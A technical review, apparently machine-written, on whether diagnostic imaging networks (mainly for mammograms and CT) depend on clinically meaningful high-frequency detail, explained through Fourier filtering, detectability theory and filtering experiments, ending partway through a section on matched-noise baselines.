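# Whether medical-imaging networks rely on clinically meaningful features: testing dependence on high spatial frequencies against radiological knowledge

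## Spatial frequency, image filtering and the question they raise about diagnostic networks

A diagnostic network is a computer program that takes a medical image and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a disease. Its developers supply a large collection of images with known diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the scores agree with the diagnoses. The developers do not specify which signs of disease the network should use, so it may do as well as a radiologist on a test set without their knowing which properties of the image produce the scores. Researchers can test this by removing something from the image, often fine detail by blurring, and measuring how the scores change.

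*Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* (Oleszkiewicz, Makino et al., 2020) found that blurring lowered the accuracy of two networks that perform at the level of radiologists. The drop alone does not show whether the networks rely on clinically meaningful detail. Some breast cancers first appear as specks of calcium well under a millimetre wide, which blurring removes, so a network that depends on them should do worse. But fine detail also includes noise and traces of the particular scanner, and a network that depends on those would also do worse on blurred images and may fail at another hospital.

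That experiment used mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. A standard screening exam has at least four images, one from above and one at an angle for each breast. The specks are microcalcifications, and radiologists often have to zoom in a long way to see them. The other main group of findings, soft tissue lesions, consists of masses (areas of dense tissue), asymmetries (dense areas on one side that do not qualify as masses) and architectural distortions (places where something tethers the tissue and thin straight lines radiate from the spot). Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, pooled these three because they are much less localised than microcalcifications, so a radiologist has to consider a larger part of the image.

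### Splitting an image into waves

Spatial frequency is how often brightness alternates over a distance. A pattern with one light and one dark stripe in every millimetre has a frequency of one cycle per millimetre; make the stripes four times narrower and it has four. Any digital image, however irregular, is a sum of striped patterns like these, smooth waves of brightness that differ in spacing, direction and strength. The Fourier transform is the calculation that finds them. For an image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, in which $X_{m,n}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$, it is a sum over all the pixels:

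$$F(k,l) = \sum_{m,n} X_{m,n}\, \exp\left[-2\pi i \left(kn/W + lm/H\right)\right]$$

Each $F(k,l)$ is a complex number that describes one wave, with $k$ cycles across the image and $l$ cycles down it. The number's magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the position of the crests. The term with $k = l = 0$ carries the average brightness. The usual layout puts this term in the middle, so that a term's distance from the middle gives its frequency. Gradual shading appears near the middle, while edges and specks spread much further out because abrupt changes require short waves. The inverse transform rebuilds the original image exactly.

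A wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the crest and one for the trough, so an image whose pixels are each $\beta$ millimetres wide can hold no frequency above $1/(2\beta)$ cycles per millimetre. This is the Nyquist limit. For example, it is 5 cycles per millimetre for 0.1 mm pixels. A finer pattern in the body appears in the image as a false pattern at a lower frequency, unless the detector blurs it away first.

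### Two kinds of low-pass filter

A low-pass filter removes the frequencies above a cutoff. The recipe has three steps: transform the image, multiply every wave by a number between 0 and 1, and transform back. The set of multipliers is the mask, and filters differ only in its shape. Makino and colleagues used a Gaussian mask,

$$M = \exp\left(\frac{-D^2}{2D_0^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the frequency of the wave and $D_0$ the cutoff. "Cutoff" is a slightly misleading word here, because a wave exactly at $D_0$ keeps $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.607, of its strength. At half the cutoff a wave keeps 0.88 of it, at twice the cutoff 0.14, and at three times about 0.01. The effect on the picture is a familiar soft blur. Each point spreads into a small Gaussian spot with a standard deviation of $1/(2\pi D_0)$, which for a cutoff of 1 cycle per millimetre comes to 0.16 mm.

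The computer counts cycles per image, whereas the anatomy comes in millimetres. To get from one to the other, Makino and colleagues multiply the cutoff by the length of the image's shorter side:

$$D_0^{\text{img}} = D_0 \cdot \alpha \cdot \beta$$

with $\alpha$ the shorter side in pixels and $\beta$ again the millimetres per pixel. Take a square image of 2,000 pixels a side at 0.1 mm each, so 200 mm of tissue. A cutoff of 1 cycle per millimetre becomes 1 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 cycles per image. The Nyquist limit of 5 cycles per millimetre becomes 1,000, which is half the number of pixels, as it should be. Without the conversion, one mask would blur two mammograms by different amounts whenever their pixel sizes differed. There is a trap in the units as well. Some authors give the severity of a filter as a wavelength, and then a larger number means a heavier blur: the range that Makino and colleagues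 tested, 0.17 to 4 mm, runs from about 5.9 cycles per millimetre down to 0.25.

The alternative, used by Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, is the ideal filter, whose mask is 1 up to the cutoff and 0 beyond it. It is called ideal because it separates the bands cleanly, but the sharp cutoff causes ringing. In an unfiltered edge, the short waves cancel the ripples of the long ones. When the filter removes the short waves, the ripples remain as faint bands parallel to the edge that overshoot by about 9% of its height. A point-like bright speck gains a dark ring about 13% as strong as its own peak, with weaker rings outside that. The ideal filter therefore adds structure to the image as well as removing it, and a loss of accuracy might come from the added structure. Makino and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it leaves no visible artefacts.

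### Putting a number on the loss

For a disease as rare as cancer in a screening population, the plain percentage of correct answers is nearly useless. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues put the share of screened patients with cancer below 0.5%, so a program that called everyone healthy would be right more than 99.5% of the time. (The same rarity shaped how they trained their networks. Only a biopsy gives a firm label, and they had too few, so they started the training on radiologists' own ratings of risk, which are noisier but come with every exam.)

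The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. With 100 of each, an AUC of 0.90 means that the diseased case scores higher in 9,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would not change if blurring lowered every score by the same amount, but a clinic with a fixed threshold for recalling patients would recall fewer of them.

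A fall in AUC under blurring still has two possible causes. The filter may have removed information that the network needed, or the information may remain but the network does badly because the images no longer resemble those it was trained on. The second cause is called distribution shift, and networks can perform very poorly under it. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network to recognise objects in photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They then tested it on photographs with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but the network's accuracy fell to chance. A network of the same design did better than people when it was both trained and tested on uniform noise.

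### How high frequencies came under suspicion

Concern about networks relying on fine detail began with work on ordinary photographs. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) tried to explain why convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition, scored extremely well on new test images yet could change their answers after a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels. They proposed that training and test photographs share superficial statistics, and that a network can score well by using these without learning anything about objects. To test this, they needed images in which the statistics changed but the objects stayed recognisable. Filtering could produce such images because the power of the waves in a natural photograph is roughly inversely proportional to the square of their frequency, so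 little of the power is in the fine detail.

One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. An ideal low-pass filter kept frequencies up to 11 cycles per image, out of a Nyquist limit of 16. A 200-layer network trained on the unfiltered photographs misclassified 5.22% of unfiltered test images and 23.37% of filtered ones. The 28-percentage-point gap that the paper highlights comes from a different network, trained on images missing a random tenth of their frequencies. That network misclassified 5.9% of test images filtered the same way and 34.19% of low-pass filtered ones.

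Jo and Bengio used example pictures to support their claim that people can still recognise the filtered objects, but they did not test this on people. When they trained the same network design on low-pass images, its error rate was 7.07% on low-pass test images and 6.35% on unfiltered ones. The low frequencies therefore contained nearly all the information the task required, and most of the jump to 23.37% was due to distribution shift. Jo and Bengio would not have considered this a defence of the network. Training on a mixture of all the versions reduced the gap to under 2 percentage points, but they interpreted this as superficial robustness to the filters in the mixture.

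The next year, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested people on distorted photographs in 82,880 trials, showing each photograph for a fifth of a second and asking them to pick one of 16 categories. People were clearly more robust to both low-pass and high-pass filtering than the three networks in the comparison.

The best-known version of this suspicion comes from a second paper by the same laboratory, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Its test pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the figure was 22.1%. Training the network on photographs repainted in the styles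 of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, raised this to 81%. The retrained network also coped better with almost every distortion except low-pass filtering, where it did worse than the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that it might have come to rely on sharp edges. Outlines are fine detail too, so a network that classifies by shape can still depend heavily on high frequencies.

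Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) have since challenged the texture result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that the texture in the hybrid pictures also filled the background and carried bits of outline with it, and that people had answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the shuffling, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. These results do not rule out reliance on high frequencies, however, because the smoothing filter preserves edges and, in the team's own checks, left about half of the high-frequency energy in place.

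The best networks now do at least as well as people on distorted photographs. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenCLIP, a large network, scored 78% on a benchmark of such images, where people averaged 72%. Blurring the images first lowered the network's score to 72% and made its mistakes more like people's. A measure of how far the network and people err on the same images, on which 0 is chance and two people reach 0.43, rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The blur was strong, with a cutoff of about 14 cycles per image, when the pixels could represent up to 112. Wolff and colleagues attribute the match to the eye, because human vision works roughly as a low-pass filter when an image is seen for only 200 milliseconds. If they are right, people's indifference to fine detail in these experiments is partly due to the eye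 and the short viewing time. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the detail is informative, and the network did lose six points of accuracy without it.

### Why mammograms may be different

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues report that by 2020, researchers regarded sensitivity to low-pass filtering as undesirable for photographs, because the filter mostly removes what people cannot make sense of. But the group argued that some sensitivity is desirable for mammograms.

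A Gaussian low-pass filter weakens small details far more than large ones. Take a speck whose brightness falls away smoothly from its centre and which is about a quarter of a millimetre wide at half its height, or two to three pixels in the example above. A cutoff of 1 cycle per millimetre leaves 28% of its peak contrast, while a smooth mass 12 mm wide keeps 99.9%. The speck also contributes almost nothing to the image's total power. Filtering seemed harmless for photographs on the assumption that frequencies with little power carry little content, but that assumption fails for a speck that may decide the diagnosis. A dog in a photograph usually fills much of the frame, so it remains visible after a blur that would erase microcalcifications.

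Shrinking an image removes fine detail, just as filtering out high frequencies does. Networks for photographs commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, each pixel of the 200 mm mammogram covers 0.9 mm, the Nyquist limit drops to 0.56 cycles per millimetre, and the speck is about a quarter of a pixel wide. This limits what general surveys of medical images can contribute. Burgert and colleagues extended their tests to five medical collections, among them tissue slides, skin photographs and chest X-rays, and found that dependence on texture varied considerably between them, but they used 224 by 224 pixel versions of the images and included no mammograms.

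Even in photographs, how much fine detail matters depends on the task. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) reports a filtering experiment with a small ResNet on *fine-grained* classification, which means telling apart closely similar categories, such as bird species. Light blurring helped slightly, presumably by removing noise. Heavy blurring made accuracy collapse, while high-pass filters of the same sizes reduced it only gradually. Finding a few specks in ordinary breast tissue is closer to this kind of task than to telling a dog from a truck.

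This defence is harder to make for soft tissue lesions. The 12 mm mass lost almost none of its contrast, so a network that does worse on masses after the same blur must depend on something finer than the bulk of the lesion. That could be the sharpness of the border or the thin lines of an architectural distortion, both of which Makino and colleagues show fading under the filter, or it could be something unrelated to the lesion.

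## What the high frequencies of a medical image contain

To interpret a filtering test, one has to know beforehand which findings the filter should hide. Radiologists describe findings by size, and a size converts into a frequency. A wave has one light half and one dark half per cycle, so the wave that best matches an object of width $d$ has a period of about $2d$:

$$f \approx \frac{1}{2d}$$

A calcium speck 0.2 mm wide spans half a cycle of a wave with a frequency of 2.5 cycles per millimetre, and a mass 10 mm wide spans half a cycle at 0.05 cycles per millimetre. A Gaussian low-pass filter with a cutoff (standard deviation) of 1 cycle per millimetre multiplies the amplitude of the first wave by $e^{-2.5^2/2}$, or about 0.04, and that of the second by $e^{-0.05^2/2}$, or about 0.999.

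### Findings and their bands

Lesion-detection experiments give some realistic sizes for breast lesions. Houbrechts, Cockmartin and colleagues (2025), in *A virtual imaging study of microcalcification detection performance in digital breast tomosynthesis*, inserted calcifications from biopsy specimens into images of healthy breasts. They chose specks 0.165 to 0.24 mm thick because readers in a pilot study found specks of that size only some of the time. Jonnalagadda, Barufaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search*, simulated a 0.3 mm speck and a 7 mm mass. For the chest and the skeleton, the sizes below are textbook orders of magnitude, accurate to within a factor of about two. The last column shows how much strength the matching waves keep after the Gaussian filter just described.

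| Finding | Width that matters | Matching band (cycles/mm) | Strength left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | 0.1–0.5 mm | 1–5 | 61% to almost none |
| Spicules (thin lines radiating from a mass) and the lines of an architectural distortion | 0.2–1 mm | 0.5–2.5 | 88% to 4% |
| Hairline fractures | 0.1–0.5 mm | 1–5 | 61% to almost none |
| Bone texture (the struts inside a bone) | 0.1–0.2 mm, about 0.5–1 mm apart | 1–5 | 61% to almost none |
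| Fine lung lines (thickened walls between small units of the lung) | 1–2 mm | 0.25–0.5 | 97% to 88% |
| Breast masses | 5–30 mm | 0.02–0.1 | over 99% |
| Effusions (fluid around the lung) | 30–150 mm | 0.003–0.02 | over 99.9% |
| Enlarged heart | 150 mm or more | about 0.003 or less | over 99.9% |

Each row gives a prediction. For example, if a network recognises an enlarged heart by its width, this filter should barely affect its accuracy, and a large drop would need another explanation. The fine lines of a chest radiograph count as high-frequency detail in that setting, but a filter that nearly erases a small calcification leaves most of their contrast intact.

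The rule oversimplifies by treating each finding as a single wave. A small object also contains long waves, which the filter preserves. A flat, round speck 0.2 mm across keeps about 18% of its contrast at the centre, compared with 4% for its matching wave. Whether it remains visible depends on its original brightness. In the examples Oleszkiewicz and colleagues show, faint microcalcifications vanished under mild filtering, while conspicuous ones faded badly only under severe filtering.

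Large lesions with sharp borders also extend into the high band. At 1 cycle per millimetre, a flat disc 10 mm across still has components up to about 1% as strong as its zero-frequency term, while a smooth blob of the same width has practically none. A spiculated mass covers an even wider range of frequencies, with its bulk below 0.1 cycles per millimetre and its spicules around 1. The frequencies of a spicule also depend on direction. It is 0.3 mm wide but may be 10 mm long, so it has high frequencies across its width and only low ones along its length.

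### How much signal a band can carry

A lesion's short waves must keep enough contrast through the detector to stand out from everything else in the image. The detector blurs the image, and its modulation transfer function, $T$, gives the fraction of contrast that a wave keeps at each frequency. $T$ is 1 for the longest waves and falls as they get shorter. Averaging over a square pixel 0.1 mm wide alone reduces the contrast of a wave along the pixel rows to 90% at 2.5 cycles per millimetre and 64% at 5. Light spreading inside the detector reduces it further.

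Quantum noise comes from the random arrival of X-ray photons. Neighbouring pixels receive their photons independently, so this noise has roughly equal power at all frequencies, and a higher dose makes it weaker relative to the image. The patient's normal anatomy can also hide a lesion. A mammogram flattens the whole breast into one image, so the tissue above and below a lesion overlaps it. Medical physicists call this anatomical noise.

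Burgess, Jacobson and Judy found in *Detection of lesions in mammographic structure* (1999) that the power of breast tissue falls with spatial frequency $f$ in proportion to $1/f^\beta$. The exponent $\beta$ averaged about 3 and ranged from 2 to 4. With an exponent of 3, the tissue has a thousandth as much power at 1 cycle per millimetre as at 0.1 cycles per millimetre.

The detectability index $d'$ combines these quantities. It is the distance between the average score of images with the lesion and the average score of images without it, in units of the scores' standard deviation. For bell-shaped scores, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a $d'$ of 2 to 0.92. The ideal observer, a theoretical reader who knows the lesion and the statistics of the noise exactly, reaches

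$$d'^2 = \iint \frac{|W(u,v)|^2\; T(u,v)^2}{N(u,v)}\, du\, dv$$

The integral runs over all horizontal and vertical frequencies $u$ and $v$, where $W$ is the spectrum of the lesion before detector blur and $N$ is the noise power. *On anthropomorphic decision making in a model observer* (2015) takes from Mainprize and colleagues a measure of how strongly breast tissue masks a lesion. This measure uses the same terms and counts breast structure as part of the noise. A frequency therefore contributes a lot if the lesion is strong there compared with the noise, even if it is weak in absolute terms. Abbey and Eckstein (2014), in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, give the corresponding method for reading an image, which weights each frequency by the target's spectrum divided by the noise power.

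In a mammogram, $N$ is approximately $T^2 B/f^\beta + Q$, where $Q$ is the quantum noise. The detector blurs the anatomy just as it blurs the lesion, so $T$ cancels out at low frequencies, where anatomy dominates. Neither a sharper detector nor a higher dose would help much there. At high frequencies $Q$ dominates, and both matter. In tomosynthesis, which combines several low-dose X-ray images from different angles into slices, Houbrechts and colleagues took the power above about 1 cycle per millimetre as an estimate of quantum noise. An ordinary mammogram has a higher dose per image, so quantum noise starts to dominate at a higher frequency.

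For a small lesion in quantum noise, the integral gives a $d'$ proportional to contrast times diameter, so a speck half as wide needs twice the contrast. For a large lesion in anatomical noise, stretching the lesion while keeping its shape gives a different rule. The contrast needed for a fixed $d'$ grows as

$$\text{diameter}^{(\beta-2)/2}$$

With $\beta = 3$, the contrast needed to detect a lesion grows with the square root of its diameter. Larger lesions need more contrast because they lie at lower spatial frequencies, where the anatomy is strongest. If $\beta$ is below 2, as Abbey and Eckstein report for some CT reconstructions of the breast, larger lesions are easier to see.

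*Human observer detection experiments with mammograms and power‐law noise* (Burgess, Jacobson and Judy, 2001) tested this on people by adding images of four real tumours, rescaled to between 0.5 and 16 mm, to normal mammograms. Two physicists and a radiologist had to say which of two images contained the tumour. Above 1 mm, the contrast they needed for 92% correct answers rose with diameter to the power 0.3, so a 16 mm tumour needed about 2.3 times as much as a 1 mm one. In artificial noise with the same average spectrum, the power was 0.44 for people and, as the formula predicts, 0.5 for the model observers. The gap between 0.3 and 0.44 suggests that breast structure does not act as purely random noise when the reader knows where to look. In a search task, where the tumour could be anywhere, the two backgrounds gave the same results.

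The integral may also help explain why a blur that leaves masses looking almost unchanged might still reduce a network's accuracy. Suppose a solid ball is 10 mm across, $\beta = 3$, and quantum noise masks everything above 1 cycle per millimetre. About 90% of the ball's power lies below 0.1 cycles per millimetre, but after dividing by the anatomical noise, about 90% of $d'^2$ comes from above 0.1. An ideal low-pass filter with its cutoff at 0.25 would remove three quarters of $d'^2$ and so halve $d'$, although the ball would still be plainly visible. Real masses have rougher and vaguer borders, so the share of their $d'^2$ at high frequencies is probably smaller. Even so, a perfect reader would depend partly on frequencies well above a mass's matching frequency.

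A Gaussian filter weakens the lesion and the noise by the same factor at each frequency, so the factor cancels in the integral. The ideal observer would lose nothing until the weakened waves became smaller than the rounding of the pixel values. A network that was never trained on blurred images cannot correct for the weakening, but one trained on them could in principle learn part of the correction. An ideal filter removes all frequencies beyond its cutoff completely, so nothing remains there to recover.

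Measured values of $d'$ are also less exact than the formula makes them appear. *Assessment of image quality and detectability in computed tomography* compares indices calculated from the transfer functions and noise spectra that seven laboratories supplied, using a simpler observer than the ideal one. For one series of scans, the results varied by 39%. The laboratories agreed much better on how $d'$ changed with dose, to within 8.2%, so the index is more reliable for comparing two conditions than as an absolute limit.

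### Fine detail that is not disease

Healthy tissue also contains high-frequency detail that can make small findings harder to detect. When Houbrechts and colleagues asked three medical physicists to find clusters of specks, the readers' average AUC was 0.70 in real breasts and 0.74 to 0.76 in artificial backgrounds. Real breasts also produced more false alarms. The team attributes this to ligaments, ducts and blood vessels, which the artificial backgrounds lack.

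A single exponent does not capture this fine structure. *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials* (2024) compares two computer models of the breast with exponents of 2.52 and 3.32. The model with the lower exponent had more power at high frequencies, although a lower exponent is usually taken to mean less anatomical noise. *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* (Kavuri, Gifford and Das, 2026) used the same two types of model with six observers, none of them radiologists. The observers needed more contrast to find a 3 mm ball than a 6 mm spiculated lesion, especially in the type with the finer structure.

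The power spectrum also doesn't determine what a reader can distinguish, because it records how strong the waves are but not how they line up. A speck and a patch of noise can have the same spectrum. Jonnalagadda and colleagues compared twelve radiologists with a CNN and with linear observers, which score an image by matching it to a fixed template. In the search for specks in single slices, the CNN did at least as well as the radiologists. The standard linear observer did significantly worse than the CNN, and most of its false alarms were normal anatomy that the radiologists never looked at. The task was simulated, but the CNN picked out small specks in it without mistaking all fine detail for disease.

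The equipment also adds detail to the image. An anti-scatter grid is a set of thin lead strips in front of the detector that absorbs stray X-rays. If the grid stays still during the exposure, it casts a regular pattern of shadows. A grid with four strips per millimetre produces a pattern at 4 cycles per millimetre, but pixels 0.2 mm wide can represent only frequencies up to 2.5 cycles per millimetre. Any part of the pattern that the detector's blur doesn't remove therefore appears as false stripes at 1 cycle per millimetre. A filter that removes only frequencies above that would leave the stripes in the image.

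In CT, the high band depends heavily on the reconstruction kernel, the filter that the scanner's software applies when it calculates slices from the raw measurements. *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography* explains that a hard kernel gives finer resolution but more noise, while a soft kernel gives coarser resolution but less noise. Radiologists tend to want hard kernels for lung and bone and soft ones for soft tissue, so the kernel can indicate what the doctor was looking for. The kernel also alters texture measurements, and according to the review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* it is often their largest source of variation, ahead of dose.

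Many measurements of a tumour change from one scan to the next even when nobody has deliberately changed the kernel. Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation*, calculated 4,032 brightness, shape and texture features from pairs of CT scans of the same patients. In 31 lung cancer patients, scanned twice within 15 minutes on the same scanner, 73.5% of the features were stable. In 19 patients with head and neck cancer, whose scans were up to four days apart and used different protocols, only 34.0% were. The second group also had different tumours and wider margins of error, so the gap cannot be attributed to protocol alone.

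Image processing affects mammograms much as the reconstruction kernel affects CT images. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* explains that the machine first corrects for faulty detector elements and uneven response. Proprietary software then compresses the range of brightness and may sharpen the image or suppress noise. According to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, companies design their AI products for processed images because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed ones for long. Manufacturers update the processing software, and some adjust it to local preferences. *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (2025), which covers 497 machines of seven models in the United Kingdom, found between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use across machines of each model. Images of the same test object from the same model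 could look very different. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* cites evidence that processing also changes how many microcalcifications radiologists detect.

Compression and lettering also leave traces at high frequencies. Standard JPEG compression processes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the high frequencies in each block coarsely. At 0.1 mm per pixel, visible block edges would repeat every 0.8 mm, or at 1.25 cycles per millimetre, in the same band as microcalcifications. Text burned into the image, such as a marker for the left or right side, has sharp edges, so it has some power at every frequency. However, its strokes may be 1 or 2 mm wide, and strokes of that width keep most of their contrast after the filter in the table is applied. A network that relies on the marker could therefore go through a low-pass test without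 losing accuracy.

### How a kernel change alters a program's output

The effect of a kernel is easy to isolate because a scanner can reconstruct the same raw measurements twice with different kernels. Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, did this with 300 lung screening scans from Tianjin and ran a commercial AI program on the results. The program had to decide whether each scan contained a nodule that should determine the patient's follow-up, with two radiologists' consensus as the standard. It identified 77.5% of the scans with such a nodule when the slices came from a medium-soft kernel, and 31.5% when they came from a sharp kernel at the same slice thickness.

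The program still found most of the nodules, detecting 87.4% with the medium-soft kernel and 82.0% with the sharp one, a difference that chance could explain. But the type it assigned changed. Of the 62 nodules that it detected in the sharp images and ranked as the patient's largest, it labelled 46 as calcified although the radiologists had called them solid and uncalcified. Calcified nodules do not count towards follow-up, so these scans came out negative. A sharp kernel exaggerates edges and could push a small nodule's brightness towards that of calcium, but Mao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

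Two details weaken this result as evidence against neural networks. The radiologists had judged nodule type on the medium-soft images, which gives that kernel an advantage in any comparison with their judgments. Also, the program detects nodules with deep networks but classifies them as solid, part-solid or nonsolid with a random forest, an older method that here uses five hand-designed measurements of brightness and texture.

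Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, tested one neural network on pairs of soft and sharp reconstructions. The sharp kernel raised high-frequency noise about fivefold. The network's confidence that a nodule was present did not change significantly, but its measured diameter shifted by an average of 0.27 mm. This small shift moved 8 of 155 nodules across the 6 or 8 mm thresholds that guide follow-up. Both studies found that the kernel affected the description of a nodule much more than its detection. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both detectors were trained on the same public collection of scans, LUNA16.

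Soliman also simulated a kernel change by filtering the images. The simulation shifted the diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real change did, but altered the frequency content of the pixels only about an eighth as much. Filtering an image after reconstruction is therefore a poor substitute for reconstructing it with a different kernel. Four simple measurements of noise and sharpness, taken from the pixels, distinguished the real reconstructions with an AUC of about 0.95. On scans of an artificial object, the same measurements almost perfectly separated reconstructions that had identical labels in their file headers.

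The evidence for mammography is less direct, because women in screening programmes don't have the same exam repeated on each manufacturer's machine. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports an AI program's suspicion scores by manufacturer. After adjustment for breast density, age, family history and other differences, the scores averaged 6.41 on Philips machines, 16.60 on Siemens and 15.79 on GE. The machines can differ in detector and dose as well as in processing, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the high frequencies.

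### What resizing removes

Many networks never receive the high frequencies because their developers shrink the images first. An adult chest radiograph covers roughly 350 to 430 mm, so at 224 pixels across, each pixel spans 1.6 to 1.9 mm. The shortest period the image can represent is then 3.1 to 3.8 mm, a limit of about 0.3 cycles per millimetre. Effusions and enlarged hearts remain clear, and a 5 mm nodule is about three pixels wide. Lung lines 1 mm wide correspond to 0.5 cycles per millimetre, which is above the limit, as are hairline fractures and bone texture. At 1,024 pixels, the limit rises to between 1.2 and 1.5 cycles per millimetre, which is enough to show the lung lines but not the finest fractures.

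The method of shrinking also affects how small details appear. When the 200 mm mammogram is shrunk to 224 pixels and the software averages the brightness over each new pixel, a 0.2 mm speck that falls inside one pixel keeps about 4% of its contrast. If the software instead picks one original pixel for each new one, the speck has about a 4% chance of appearing at full contrast, enlarged to nearly a millimetre, and otherwise disappears. Picking pixels also shifts high-frequency noise and grid patterns into the lower frequencies, where they can be mistaken for anatomy.

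"High frequency" can therefore mean quite different things in different papers. Suppose two teams each define it as the upper half of the available range. For full-size mammograms with 0.1 mm pixels, that band begins at 2.5 cycles per millimetre, the scale of a 0.2 mm calcification. For chest radiographs at 224 pixels, it begins at 0.13 to 0.16 cycles per millimetre, which corresponds to details 3 to 4 mm wide, such as small nodules and the edges of ribs. The starting points differ by a factor of 16 to 19, so a result for one band is little evidence about the other.

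## How to measure whether a network depends on a frequency band

Dependence on a frequency band is the change in a network's output or accuracy when a researcher removes that band from its input. Let $f$ be the trained network, $x$ an image, and $R_B x$ the same image without the frequencies in band $B$. For a single image, the change is $f(x) - f(R_B x)$. For a test set, it is

$$\Delta_B = \text{AUC}(f \text{ on the originals}) - \text{AUC}(f \text{ on the filtered images})$$

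Each value holds for one trained network, one filter and one set of images.

People draw three different conclusions from a positive $\Delta_B$. The weakest is that the output changes when the band is missing, which is all that $\Delta_B$ measures. Another is that the band carries information about the disease, which is a claim about the images, independent of any network. The strongest is that the trained network uses this information. A network may fail on blurred mammograms because of distribution shift, even if it never used microcalcifications. A band may also carry plenty of information that the network did not learn to use.

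Statisticians draw a similar distinction for ordinary variables such as age or blood pressure. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define *model reliance* as a fixed model's error after scrambling one variable, divided by its error before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the error doubles. *Algorithm reliance* compares a model fitted with the variable to one fitted without it. They note that this doesn't measure how much either model relies on the variable. They also define *model class reliance*, the range of reliance among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If even the lowest value in the range is high, every model in that group relies heavily on the variable. They could compute the range for some simple types of model, but computing it for neural networks remained an open problem.

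Filtering only the test images is close to measuring model reliance, and retraining on filtered images measures algorithm reliance.

### The first experiment on mammograms

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues did both, using 229,426 screening exams from 141,473 patients. They tested two networks. The Deep Multi-View classifier (DMV) takes all four images of an exam at once. The Globally-Aware Multiple Instance Classifier (GMIC) takes one image, uses a small network to pick out suspicious patches, and passes these to a larger network.

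The team trained both networks on unaltered images, then altered the test images in four ways: removing the high frequencies, removing the low frequencies, adding random noise to every pixel, or cutting the image into 64 squares and shuffling them. The table's comparison with matched noise is explained below.

| Test images | DMV: AUC | DMV: difference from matched noise | GMIC: AUC | GMIC: difference from matched noise |
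|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.83 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Low-pass filtered | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.87 | +0.10 |
| High-pass filtered | 0.54 | −0.15 | 0.59 | −0.13 |
| Strong noise | 0.69 | – | 0.73 | – |
| Shuffled squares | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.70 | −0.08 |

Removing the high frequencies lowered DMV's score by 0.06 and GMIC's by 0.04, while removing the low frequencies brought both close to chance. But a high-pass filter also removes the average brightness and the whole outline of the breast, leaving images that look nothing like mammograms and that neither network saw in training. The drop to near chance therefore doesn't show that the low band holds nearly all the information.

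Shuffling leaves a microcalcification inside one of the squares intact, yet both networks did much worse on the shuffled images than on low-pass images. This suggests that they depend on something besides fine detail, perhaps how the tissue is arranged, although they may also have done worse because a shuffled breast is an unfamiliar input.

The paper doesn't make clear how severe its filters are. It gives the cutoff as 2.0 mm and, in the same sentence, as a quantity in cycles per millimetre. If the cutoff is a frequency of 2 cycles per millimetre, the low-pass filter keeps the wave that matches a speck 0.4 mm wide, which has a frequency of 1.25 cycles per millimetre. If it is a wavelength of 2 mm, the cutoff frequency is 0.5 cycles per millimetre and the filter removes that wave. In one of the paper's plots, larger cutoffs mean milder filtering, which fits a frequency, but the group's later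 study, by Makino and colleagues, gave severities as wavelengths. The AUCs are therefore hard to relate to the sizes of particular lesions.

### The matched-noise baseline

Any large change to an image might disrupt a network's predictions, whatever the change removes. To control for this, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues compared each alteration with random noise of the same average size. They measured size by the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. For an image of $n$ pixels, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so $\sigma$ can be chosen to match the size of the change the filter makes.

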